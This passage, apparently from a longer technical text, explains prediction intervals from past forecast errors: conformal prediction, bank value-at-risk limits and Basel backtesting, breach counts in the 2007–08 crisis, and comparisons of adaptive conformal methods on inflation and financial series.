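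Using forecasts up to early 2008, they found that the inflation fans separated likely from unlikely cases up to about a year ahead, while the growth fans barely did so beyond one quarter. They also found strong evidence that the inflation forecasts with the shortest horizon were miscalibrated, though only slightly.

In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) point out that intervals based only on past errors do not, by design, reflect warning signs such as strain in financial markets. In December 2007, as a recession was beginning, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who had daily contact with bond dealers and supervised the largest banks, put the probability of a fall in US output at roughly 15%. The average distribution from a survey of professional forecasters showed much less risk of a decline.

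### Whole distributions from past errors

Conformal prediction can also produce a full distribution. A conformal predictive system adds each of n past errors to the new forecast and uses the results as the steps of a cumulative distribution. If the errors are exchangeable, the next outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 ranges these points mark off, so each cumulative probability is known to within 1/(n + 1).

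The baker in the first section had 19 past errors and a forecast of 200 loaves. Fifteen of the errors were below +10, so the probability of selling at most 210 loaves is between 15/20 and 16/20, or 75–80%. The probability of selling more than 241, which would take an error larger than any in the record, is between 0 and 5%. The system doesn't specify how that probability is spread across sales above 241.

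Allen, Pescara and Ziegel (2026), in *Residual distribution predictive systems*, study a variant based on a regression's errors, or residuals. When the errors come from data not used to fit the regression, as in split conformal prediction, the variant is identical to the usual conformal system. When they come from the same data used to fit it, the variant works with any regression method, whereas the usual system works only with certain ones. For some methods, though, the upper and lower probabilities can be too far apart to be useful.

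Both systems guarantee that a calibrated distribution lies between their upper and lower bounds if the data are exchangeable, but inflation data are not exchangeable. A conformal system that gave equal weight to every error since 1960 would probably have been too wide for US inflation in the 1990s, as the normal no-change forecast seems to have been.

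## Trading-loss limits at banks

A bank's trading desk gets a new forecast error every working day, while a central bank collects only a handful of independent ones in a decade. The desk therefore has enough data to set a limit that losses should rarely exceed, usually called value at risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is a breach, and a year of about 250 trading days should have two or three breaches.

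VaR is a one-sided prediction interval, since an unexpectedly large gain is not a breach. The forecast is usually close to zero, so the daily profits and losses serve as the errors. Last year's results may reflect different positions from today's, so banks apply past market movements to the positions they hold now and calculate the profit or loss that each past day would have produced.

### Three ways to set the limit

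The simplest method assumes a normal distribution. The bank calculates the standard deviation of, say, the last 250 results and multiplies it by 2.33, because a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time.

Historical simulation uses a quantile of the past results instead. With 250 daily results, the 99% limit is around the second or third largest loss. If the results are exchangeable, the next result has a 2 in 251 (0.8%) chance of being worse than the second largest loss and a 3 in 251 (1.2%) chance of being worse than the third. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) describes historical simulation as a variant of conformal prediction that keeps the signs of the errors. The method works for any shape of distribution, but the limit is determined by only two or three bad days.

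Both methods give every day in the window equal weight, although volatile days cluster together. In 1982 Robert Engle introduced ARCH, a model in which the variance of the next return depends on the squares of recent ones. Tim Bollerslev's GARCH model of 1986 adds the previous variance forecast:

σ²ₜ = ω + a·r²ₜ₋₁ + b·σ²ₜ₋₁,

where r is the day's profit or loss, σ is the forecast standard deviation, and the bank estimates ω, a and b from past data. A large loss or gain raises the next day's forecast, and the effect then fades geometrically.

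The bank can combine this model with ranking in a method called filtered historical simulation. It divides each past result by the standard deviation forecast for that day, takes the 1% quantile of these standardized errors, and multiplies it by tomorrow's forecast standard deviation. If the quantile is −2.6 and the forecast is $2 million, the loss limit is $5.2 million. The variance equation accounts for changing volatility, and the ranking accounts for fat tails.

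### When volatility doubles

Suppose a bank's daily results are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles from $1 million to $2 million. The correct 99% limit rises from $2.33 million to $4.65 million. The table shows a typical limit under each method, in millions of dollars, followed by the chance of a breach the next day. The first two methods use a 250-day window. The volatility model uses a = 0.06, b = 0.94 and ω = 0, the values used in J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics system in the 1990s.

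| Days since the change | Normal | Historical simulation | Volatility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 (12%) | 2.33 (12%) | 2.33 (12%) |
| 10 | 2.46 (11%) | 2.51 (10%) | 3.59 (3.6%) |
| 20 | 2.59 (10%) | 2.72 (9%) | 4.12 (2.0%) |
| 60 | 3.05 (6%) | 3.48 (4%) | 4.61 (1.1%) |
| 125 | 3.68 (3%) | 4.11 (2%) | 4.65 (1.0%) |
| 250 | 4.65 (1%) | 4.65 (1%) | 4.65 (1.0%) |

After d days, the normal method's standard deviation is typically √(1 + 3d/250), and the volatility model's is √(4 − 3 × 0.94^d). Historical simulation adjusts faster than the normal method because the largest losses in the window soon come mostly from the volatile days. Over the 250 days, the normal method would have about 11 breaches, historical simulation about 8 and the volatility model about 3.

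The fast response also makes the variance estimate noisier. With these weights, the effective number of errors behind the estimate is only about 32. Even if volatility never changed, this noise would raise the breach rate from 1% to about 1.3%. A single large loss can also raise the limit too much. When the forecast standard deviation is $1 million, a loss of $5 million raises the next day's limit by 56%, whether or not volatility has changed.

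### The supervisors' count

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation. Under its 1996 rules, a bank could use its own VaR model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. The requirement was a multiple of VaR, so a bank could hold less capital by understating its risk. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore required supervisors to count the breaches in the last 250 days and raise the multiplier if there were too many.

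| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Probability if the true breach rate is 1% | Probability if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 0.40–0.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The probabilities are binomial and assume that breaches are independent. The chance that a correct model has five or more is

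1 − Σ C(250, x) × 0.01^x × 0.99^(250−x), summed over x from 0 to 4,

which is 10.8%. A model with twice the promised breach rate has a 44% chance of staying green. No single cut-off separates good models from bad ones reliably with 250 days of data, which is why the Committee created a middle zone. A bank there can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound.

The Committee wanted the increase in the multiplier to restore 99% coverage. Five breaches in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. The 99th percentile of a normal distribution is about 1.14 times the 98th, so the multiplier of 3 should rise by about 0.40. For a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the ratio is 1.30 and the multiplier would have to rise by 0.9. The Committee acknowledged that fat tails might require larger increases.

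### Testing the count and the clustering

Paul Kupiec's 1995 test compares the observed breach rate with the promised rate p. For x breaches in n days, the statistic is

LR₁ = 2[x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))].

A value above 3.84 rejects the model at the 5% level. With five breaches in 250 days and p = 0.01, it is

2[5 ln 2 + 245 ln(0.98/0.99)] = 1.96,

so the test doesn't reject. The test also penalises having too few breaches. At 250 days it rejects a model with none, or with seven or more. A correct model has a 9.5% chance of one of these results, so the test's real false-alarm rate is almost twice the nominal 5%.

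Neither this test nor the supervisors' zones take account of when breaches happen, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out. Five breaches in one week are much more dangerous than five spread over a year, because the bank has no time to raise capital between them. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether a breach is more likely on the day after another breach. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a day without a breach precedes a day with one, and define n₀₀, n₁₀ and n₁₁ in the same way. The breach rates after a quiet day and after a breach are

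π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) and π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁),

and π is the overall rate. The statistic is

LR₂ = 2 ln[(1 − π₀₁)^n₀₀ · π₀₁^n₀₁ · (1 − π₁₁)^n₁₀ · π₁₁^n₁₁] − 2 ln[(1 − π)^(n₀₀ + n₁₀) · π^(n₀₁ + n₁₁)].

Suppose the five breaches came in a run of three days and a run of two, both in the middle of the year. Then n₁₁ = 3, n₁₀ = 2, n₀₁ = 2 and n₀₀ = 242. The breach rate is 60% after a breach and 0.8% after a quiet day, and LR₂ is 19.0, far above 3.84. Five isolated breaches would give an LR₂ of only 0.2. To test the count and the clustering together, *Forecasting Value-at-Risk with Time-Varying Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis* (2012) adds the two statistics and compares the sum, which is 21.0 in this example, with 5.99.

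Christoffersen's test compares only consecutive days, so it could miss breaches that come every second or third day. The dynamic-quantile test, a later test by Engle and Simone Manganelli, also checks whether earlier breaches or the size of the current limit predict the next breach.

Since 2013, US banks have also reported where each day's result fell in the forecast distribution, according to *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017). Supervisors can therefore test the whole distribution, as is done with inflation forecasts.

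### The breaches of 2007–08

Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) collected breach counts from banks' annual filings. In 2002–06, before the financial crisis, seven banks reported 12 breaches in total, whereas correct limits would have produced about 141.

| Bank | Confidence level | Breaches in 2007 | Breaches in 2008 | Expected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
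| Credit Suisse | 99% | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 27 | – | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 4 | – | 13 |

UBS did even worse. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, it breached its 99% limit 16 times in the third quarter of 2007 alone, its first breaches since 1998. It reported 29 breaches for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008, and said its model responded slowly because it used five years of data.

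Lehman Brothers had fewer breaches than expected in 2007 and went bankrupt in 2008. A low count means only that losses rarely exceeded the limit. The limit may still be more than the bank can afford to lose, and VaR covers only trading losses over a single day.

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) examined confidential daily data from five large US banks. From the early 2000s through the financial crisis, the breach rates at four of the banks were not significantly different from 1%. But almost all the breaches came during the crisis, and tests strongly rejected the independence of breaches at every bank. The limits therefore had roughly the right marginal coverage but very poor conditional coverage.

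Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation. On average, the banks used a data window of about three years and updated their market data with a lag of about a month. Before the crisis, their average limits were about twice the size of the losses actually exceeded on 1% of days. Slow updating explains part of this gap, as do the fees and interest included in bank profits, which offset some trading losses. Northstar Risk, which sells risk software, suggests that a bank may also prefer to overstate its VaR slightly rather than risk a higher multiplier.

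O'Brien and Szerszen also fitted GARCH models directly to the banks' profits and losses. Losses still breached the resulting limits too often in the crisis, but less often than they breached the banks' own limits or those from historical simulation on the same data. The breaches also didn't cluster. However, a model of total profit and loss can't show which positions the risk comes from, so it couldn't replace a bank's internal model.

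### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates that a normal distribution would produce one such loss in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years of daily trading. Under that distribution, even a loss of eight standard deviations should occur less than once in the history of the universe.

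Some fat-tailed distributions give a loss of at least 25 standard deviations a probability that isn't negligible. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the probability of such a daily loss is about 1 in 74,000, or once in 300 years. With many funds operating, one of them could easily suffer it. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the defence that real losses have fat tails because they think even a vastly higher probability would still be negligible, which isn't true for this distribution.

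Such losses "several days in a row" are much harder to explain. If daily losses were independent, even this fat-tailed distribution would produce two of them on consecutive days only about once in 22 million years. It is far more likely that volatility had risen and the standard deviation was out of date. If the true standard deviation had become ten times the stated one, these losses would have been 2.5 standard deviations.

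### March 2020

Markets became very volatile again at the start of the pandemic. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025) compared several methods on 13 financial series, with 1,448 forecasts for each series between January 2019 and May 2025. The 95% intervals were two-sided, so large gains could fall outside them as well as large losses. The table shows the results for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

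| Method | Coverage, whole period | Average width (percentage points) | Coverage, February–April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 93.2% | 5.07 | 65.5% |
| GARCH with Student t errors | 95.0% | 4.61 | 94.5% |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 | 94.5% |
| Conformal (TCP) | 95.2% | 5.21 | 80.0% |
| Adaptive conformal | 94.4% | 5.22 | 90.9% |

In those three months, 19 of the 55 returns fell outside the historical simulation intervals, compared with three for each of the two GARCH-based methods. Volatility models did less well for gold, where GARCH with Student t errors covered only 71% of returns in the same period and filtered historical simulation covered 80%.

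The 1996 rules normally require a higher multiplier after ten breaches, but the Basle Committee allowed for leniency in extraordinary circumstances. If volatility shifts suddenly, many breaches can have the same cause, and a supervisor might require only that the bank update its model quickly. In June 2020 the European Union adopted a similar exemption, which let supervisors disregard breaches from the start of 2020 to the end of 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

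There was a good argument for this, since raising capital requirements during a crisis can force banks to sell assets, which makes markets fall further. But the S&P 500 results show that a model could adapt to much of the turmoil. If supervisors count slow adaptation as bad luck rather than a fault, banks have little reason to replace slow models.

### Conformal limits against volatility models

In the comparison by Aich and colleagues, conformal methods did well on coverage over the whole period. On average across the 13 series, TCP's coverage was 0.34 percentage points from the 95% target, compared with 0.55 for GARCH with Student t errors and 0.60 for filtered historical simulation. But coverage doesn't measure the width of the intervals or the size of the misses. Aich and colleagues also used the interval score, which is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval,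 40 times its distance from the nearer end. In 52 comparisons between TCP and four volatility-based methods, the volatility-based method scored significantly better 42 times and TCP never did. If the methods were equally good, about three of the comparisons would be significant by chance.

The lower ends of the intervals, which matter most for a loss limit, show a similar difference. Aich and colleagues tested whether 2.5% of returns fell below them, using Kupiec's test, a joint test that combines it with Christoffersen's, and the dynamic-quantile test. Filtered historical simulation passed all three on 12 of the 13 series, while TCP did so on one. The comparison is partly unfair to TCP, which is designed to miss 5% of returns in total without requiring 2.5% at each end.

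A larger weakness of the comparison is that TCP's decision trees had little training data. TCP starts from quantiles predicted by these trees, then widens the interval using the latest 60 errors. Aich and colleagues trained the trees on only 192 returns, of which about five lie in the lowest 2.5%, while the GARCH models used up to 750 returns. Before the conformal adjustment, the trees' intervals covered just 84% of S&P 500 returns. The results therefore mostly show that GARCH predicts changes in volatility better than decision trees with little data, and they don't show that conformal adjustment is worse than other ways of using past errors.

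Filtered historical simulation is very close to conformal prediction because it ranks standardized errors and takes a quantile. A fairer test would use the same GARCH forecasts for every method. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) takes a step toward this by building a conformal VaR limit on a GARCH model.

The study also provides little evidence about the 99% limits that supervisors test. A one-sided 99% conformal limit requires at least 99 past errors, so Aich and colleagues could not calculate one from 60.

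### From value at risk to expected shortfall

VaR doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a trader makes a small profit on 99.5% of days and loses $100 million on the rest. The 99% VaR shows no loss, because the large losses are too rare to affect it. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a stated share of the worst days. The trader loses $100 million on a fifth of the worst 2.5% of days, so the expected shortfall over that 2.5% is about $20 million.

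For banks that use their own models, the Basel Committee now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, calculated with market data from a period of stress. If errors are normal, this expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. If they follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 2.91 standard deviations and VaR is 2.62, so banks need more capital under the new measure when tails are fat.

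Expected shortfall is harder to test because it depends on the size of large losses, which are rare. About six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. The average of six such losses has a standard error of about 6% if results are normal, but about 25% under the t distribution. O'Brien and Szerszen found that their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to the average loss on breach days before the crisis, but too low during it.

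Expected shortfall is also harder to score than VaR. VaR has scores that are best on average when the forecaster states the correct quantile. No such score exists for expected shortfall alone, though there are scores for the two together. Aich and colleagues used one of these joint scores for the volatility models, but their conformal methods produced no expected-shortfall forecasts.

As a result, supervisors still test VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version current in August 2026, counts breaches of a one-day 99% VaR over 250 days and keeps the 1996 zone boundaries. The multiplier now rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone, the same proportional increase as the earlier rise from 3 to 4. Regulators adopt these standards on their own timetables. In 2025, for example, the European Commission postponed the new market-risk rules until January 2027.

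Each trading desk must also pass a separate test to keep using its own model. It fails if it has more than 12 breaches of its 99% limit in a year, or more than 30 of its 97.5% limit. These thresholds are lenient. A desk whose true breach rate for the 99% limit is 3%, three times the intended rate, still has a 96% chance of having no more than 12 breaches in a year if breaches are independent.

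## Seven conformal methods on 48 economic series

A trading desk can track changing risk with a volatility model such as GARCH, but forecasters of inflation or unemployment often have only a record of past errors, some of which may date from a time when the economy behaved differently. Statisticians have proposed many ways to adapt conformal prediction to changing data. Oancea (2026) tested seven conformal methods on 48 economic series in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*.

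Of the 48 series, 28 are monthly inflation rates, one for each EU country and one for the euro area. Another 13 cover the US economy and electricity demand, and seven are daily financial series such as the S&P 500 and the oil price. Every method received the same forecasts, which came from a model made of many decision trees. Oancea trained this model once, on the early part of each series. Each method then put a 90% interval around every later one-step-ahead forecast, using only earlier data. For most of the inflation series, the test ran from January 2019 to December 2025, 84 months that include the inflation surge of 2021–23.

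### Which errors to use

Split conformal prediction uses a fixed record of errors from before the test and weights them all equally. If errors later grow, the intervals don't widen. A rolling window applies the same rule to only the latest m errors.

A short window gives a noisy estimate of the right width, while a long one includes errors that are out of date. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, derives a limit on the resulting coverage error. If the error distribution drifts steadily, the part that depends on the window is

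Γ/√m + L·m/T,

where T is the length of the series, Γ measures the noise and L measures how far the distribution drifts over the whole series. This is smallest at m = (ΓT/2L)^(2/3), so the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3).

In that rule, L is the total drift, so a longer series with the same L drifts more slowly. If the drift per month (L/T) is fixed, the best window stays the same length even after another twenty years of data. The best window is four times as long if errors change at an eighth of the speed.

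Halkiewicz also found that, across 93 real series from a forecasting competition, the best window grew roughly as T^0.61 after allowing for how often each series is recorded. This is consistent with an exponent of 2/3. But T^(2/3) was a poor guide for individual series. The best window for US consumer prices was 258 months, while T^(2/3) gives 61. For the S&P 500, the best window was 17 days, the shortest tested, while T^(2/3) gives 338. Volatile days cluster, so the last few weeks best predict the size of tomorrow's error. Halkiewicz recommends choosing the window by trying several on past data.

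A window that short can also lower coverage. Halkiewicz leaves out the "+1" in the conformal rule and takes the 16th smallest of the 17 errors. Even if the errors were exchangeable, the resulting interval would cover the next one only 16 times in 18, or 88.9% of the time. The observed coverage for the S&P 500 was also 88.9%.

### Weighted errors

A forecaster can give old errors less weight instead of dropping them. The weighted method sorts the errors by size and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest error, until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes a weight for the next error, which the method treats as infinitely large because nobody knows its size yet.

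Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed in 2019 how to set the weights when conditions become more or less common but the errors under given conditions stay the same. Each error's weight is the future frequency of its condition divided by that condition's frequency in the record. Suppose energy prices rose sharply in a tenth of past months but will do so in half of future ones. Errors from those months get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If these ratios are right, the coverage guarantee still holds. But if forecasts made while energy prices are rising sharply have become less accurate, the weights don't correct for that.

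Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023) dropped the assumption that only the conditions change. For weights fixed in advance, they proved that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ.

Here w̃ᵢ is past error i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the errors and the distribution after error i and the next error swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. If the errors are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual coverage guarantee holds. Otherwise, the lost coverage is at most the sum of w̃ᵢdᵢ over the past errors.

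For example, suppose a forecaster has 100 monthly errors and a break occurred 20 months ago, so that d is 0.4 for the 80 errors before the break and zero for those after it. With equal weights, the forecaster could lose up to 80/101 × 0.4, or 32 percentage points of coverage. If the weights shrink by 5% for every month of age, the errors before the break have 34% of the total weight, and the maximum loss falls to 13 points.

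These weights reduce the effective number of errors from 100 to about 39. They also rule out finite intervals with nominal coverage above 95%, because the next error's own share of the total weight never falls below 5%, however long the record is.

### Adjusting the level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps the weights equal and changes the miscoverage level instead. After each outcome the forecaster calculates

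α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't. The target α stays at 0.1, while α(t) is the level the forecaster uses to look up the next interval's width. The learning rate γ sets how fast it changes.

With γ = 0.05, a miss moves the level from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, which raises the next interval's target coverage from 90% to 94.5%. Each hit raises the level by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. A second consecutive miss lowers the level to 0.01, which corresponds to a 99% interval. The conformal rule requires at least 99 past errors for a 99% interval, so with a record of only 60 the interval becomes infinitely wide. Two hits then raise the level to 0.02, and the interval is finite again.

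The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. If the level falls below zero, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds one, the interval is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T forecasts gives

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × Σ(α − miss(t)).

The left side is at most 1 + 2γ in absolute value. Dividing by γT shows that the share of misses is within (1 + 2γ)/(γT) of the target.

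| Learning rate | After 84 forecasts | After 500 forecasts | After 5,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| γ = 0.005 | 2.4 (no limit) | 0.40 | 0.04 |

After 500 forecasts with γ = 0.05, coverage must be at least 86%. With γ = 0.005, it could be as low as 50%. For 84 months of inflation, the guarantee is weak even with γ = 0.05. Coverage is usually better than this worst case because the level seldom ends near its limits. If the level starts at 0.10 and ends between 0 and 0.20, coverage over 84 months with γ = 0.05 is within 2.4 points of the target.

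### A correct average can hide a bad crisis

Suppose γ = 0.005 and the first 20 of 100 months are a crisis in which the intervals miss eight times. Coverage is 60%, and the level falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The record now contains large crisis errors, so the intervals stay wide after the crisis and miss only twice in the next 80 months. Coverage in those months is 97.5%, which brings the level back to 0.10. Overall coverage matches the 90% target, although the intervals were too narrow in the crisis and too wide after it.

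A faster update rate would limit the number of misses. With γ = 0.05 and the same starting level, there could be at most four in the 20 crisis months, because a fifth would have to occur when the interval is infinite, and an infinite interval can't miss. But some of the crisis intervals might then be infinite, and a central bank couldn't use those. Fast updating can also make intervals worse when the error distribution doesn't change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) simulated independent errors from a fixed distribution and found that raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 made the intervals about 7% worse on a score that combines width and misses.

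In an extreme example from *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026), a forecaster issues an infinite interval 90% of the time and an empty one the rest of the time, which gives exactly 90% long-run coverage but no information. The paper proposes measuring the size of the gap between actual and nominal coverage at each forecast and averaging these gaps, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If the 60% and 97.5% above were the true coverage rates in the two periods, the gaps would be 30 points for 20 months and 7.5 points for 80, an average of 12 points.

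Liang and colleagues also worked out how small this average gap can be. If the data are independent and the distribution changes abruptly N times in T forecasts, the smallest achievable gap is roughly proportional to √((N + 1)/T). A longer record can therefore bring the gap close to zero only if these changes become rarer. If one comes every hundred forecasts on average, N grows in proportion to T, and the gap stays above zero however long the record is.

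Their own method comes close to this limit by monitoring coverage and restarting the record when misses become too frequent or too rare. Severe changes are easy to detect this way. If the errors' standard deviation tripled, coverage would drop from 90% to 42%, and misses would typically exceed the expected number by three standard errors within about four forecasts. If coverage drops only to 80%, this takes 81 forecasts, or almost seven years of monthly data. The threshold in their proof is much higher than three standard errors. Only thousands of misses in a row would trigger a restart, so a forecaster with monthly data would have to set a lower threshold.

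### Several learning rates at once

The right learning rate depends on how fast the errors change, which the forecaster doesn't know. Fully adaptive conformal inference runs several copies of the update with different rates and averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently.

Bhatnagar and colleagues introduced a strongly adaptive method in 2023, designed to perform well over every stretch of the series, including short ones. It runs copies that start at different times and last for different periods, so some have learned only from recent data.

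PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani adapted from engineering in 2023, changes the interval's half-width r directly:

r(t+1) = base + k_P·e(t) + k_I·Σe + k_D·(e(t) − e(t−1)),

where e is 0.9 after a miss and −0.1 after a hit. The k_P term widens the interval after a miss. The k_I term uses the running total, so it keeps widening the interval for as long as misses are too frequent. The k_D term reacts when a hit follows a miss or a miss follows a hit. Thermostats and cruise control often use the same three terms.

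### Weights by similarity of regime

All these updates come only after misses. Oancea's own method is meant to react sooner by giving more weight to errors from periods that resemble the present. A statistical model sorts past months into three regimes and gives each month a probability of belonging to each. To get a past month's regime weight, the method multiplies its probability of being in each regime by the current month's probability of being in the same regime, then adds the products. For example, with two regimes, suppose the current month has an 80% probability of being calm and a 20% probability of being in crisis. A past month with a 90% probability of being calm gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one with a 10% probability gets 0.26.

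Oancea multiplies this weight by three others. One is larger for recent months, one estimates Tibshirani's frequency ratio, and one is larger for months when the forecasting model's inputs were close to their current values. The method also divides each error by its predicted size and, after each miss, adjusts the level using a mixture of learning rates.

Multiplying four weights can leave only a few past errors with much weight. If the effective number of errors falls too low, the method broadens its definition of "close", and if that isn't enough, it ignores closeness altogether. It did this for about half of the forecasts on the shorter monthly series.

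Heurich, Granz and Landgraf (2026), in *RareCP*, find similar periods in another way, by retrieving the k past errors whose circumstances are most like the present. Too few errors make the quantile noisy, and too many bring in periods that aren't similar. In their analysis the error is roughly

1/√k + (k/n)^(β/d),

where n is the length of the record, β measures how smoothly the errors change with circumstances, and d is the number of dimensions in which circumstances differ. Ignoring constants and setting β = 1, the two terms balance at k = n^(2/(2+d)). For 500 past errors, that is 63 if one variable defines similarity but only 8 if four do, and the standard conformal rule needs at least 9 errors for a 90% interval. A forecaster with a few hundred months of data can therefore match only on one or two features of the economy.

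### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, which Aich and colleagues used for market returns, adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width. For any miscoverage level α, an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y is inside. Lower is better. At 90% coverage, 2/α is 20. If the interval for inflation is 1–4% and the outcome is 4.5%, the score is 3 + 20 × 0.5 = 13. An interval of 0–5% would have scored 5.

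The factor 2/α gives the correct interval the lowest average score. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score every time and subtracts 20 times as much whenever the outcome is above the new end. These balance on average when outcomes exceed the upper end 5% of the time.

However, the score is not very sensitive near its best value. For normal errors with a known standard deviation, intervals that cover 85% of outcomes score only 2% worse than correct 90% intervals, and those that cover 95% score 4% worse. So a method can score very well with intervals that are somewhat too narrow.

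### Results

The table shows Oancea's results at 90% nominal coverage. The two rank columns show each method's average rank over the 48 series, on a scale from 1 (best score or narrowest intervals) to 7.

| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 85% | Score rank | Width rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 78% | 52% | 30 | 5.56 | 2.06 |
| Rolling window | 84% | 66% | 24 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
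| PID control | 83% | 66% | 25 | 4.52 | 3.94 |
| Adaptive | 88% | 80% | 12 | 4.38 | 5.52 |
| Fully adaptive | 88% | 81% | 12 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Strongly adaptive | 87% | 75% | 20 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Regime-aware | 89% | 81% | 10 | 3.10 | 5.60 |

Adjusting the level made the largest difference. The adaptive method's coverage on its worst series was higher than the split method's average coverage. PID control did no better than a rolling window. The two methods' lowest coverage figures matched to a tenth of a point, which suggests that PID control's corrections were too small to matter on at least one series.

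The strongly adaptive method had the best score on 32 series but covered less than 85% of outcomes on 20, far too many to be due to chance. If each series had 84 independent outcomes, correct 90% intervals would fall below 85% coverage in about 7% of series, or three or four out of 48.

Oancea recommends the regime-aware method to institutions that are accountable for the stated coverage of the intervals they publish. It had the coverage closest to 90% on average, but its intervals were the widest of the seven. The fully adaptive method looks like a better choice for most forecasters. Its coverage was almost as good, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Its intervals were clearly narrower and its scores were better. It also takes about a third of the computing time, although that hardly matters for monthly data.

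These comparisons rest on less evidence than 48 independent series would provide. The 28 inflation series share a monetary environment and one enormous shock. If a method's coverage on any two of them has a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 28 gives only about as much information as averaging two independent series. One of Oancea's tests finds differences between the methods with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, but the test assumes that all 48 series are independent, and Oancea warns against reading the p-value as if they were. The ranking shows how well the methods performed during this surge, and it might be different for another kind of shock.

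### The inflation surge

Oancea designed the regime-aware method for events like this surge. In plots for Germany and Romania, its intervals widened as soon as recent months stopped resembling earlier ones, and narrowed again once the record contained enough high-inflation months. The fully adaptive method widened its intervals later, after misses had accumulated.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two countries and a single run of the experiment. Oancea writes that the method kept the highest coverage through the surge, but its coverage on the inflation series averaged 88% over the whole test, so its coverage during the surge could still have been poor. If it covered 95% of outcomes in the other 48 months, it covered only about 78% in the 36 months of 2021–23.

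### What produced the good coverage

Oancea removed the parts of the regime-aware method one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Part removed | Interval score worsens by | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6 points |
| Adjustment of the level | 11.8% | 5.1 points |
| Predicted size of the errors | 11.9% | 3.0 points |
| Recency weights | 4.6% | 3.6 points |
| Frequency-ratio weights | 0.7% | 2.7 points |
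| Regime weights | 0.7% | 2.6 points |
| Closeness weights | 0.2% | 2.5 points |

The regime weights, which give the method its name, made almost no difference. Most of the good coverage came from adjusting the level, which the three competing adaptive methods also do. Dividing by the predicted size of the errors mattered just as much for the score, and a forecaster could add that step to any of the other methods. Oancea acknowledges that nobody can say how much the weighting itself contributes until the other methods include this step too.

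Simulations support this reading. Oancea generated seven kinds of artificial data, including one that switches between three regimes and one that combines several kinds of change. The regime-aware method had the worst average rank on the interval score. In the regime-switching simulation, even the plain split method covered 90.2% of outcomes, because its record contained all three regimes in about the right proportions. Its coverage within each regime could still have been far from 90%. When the average level of the data drifted to values not in the record, the split method's coverage fell to 42%.

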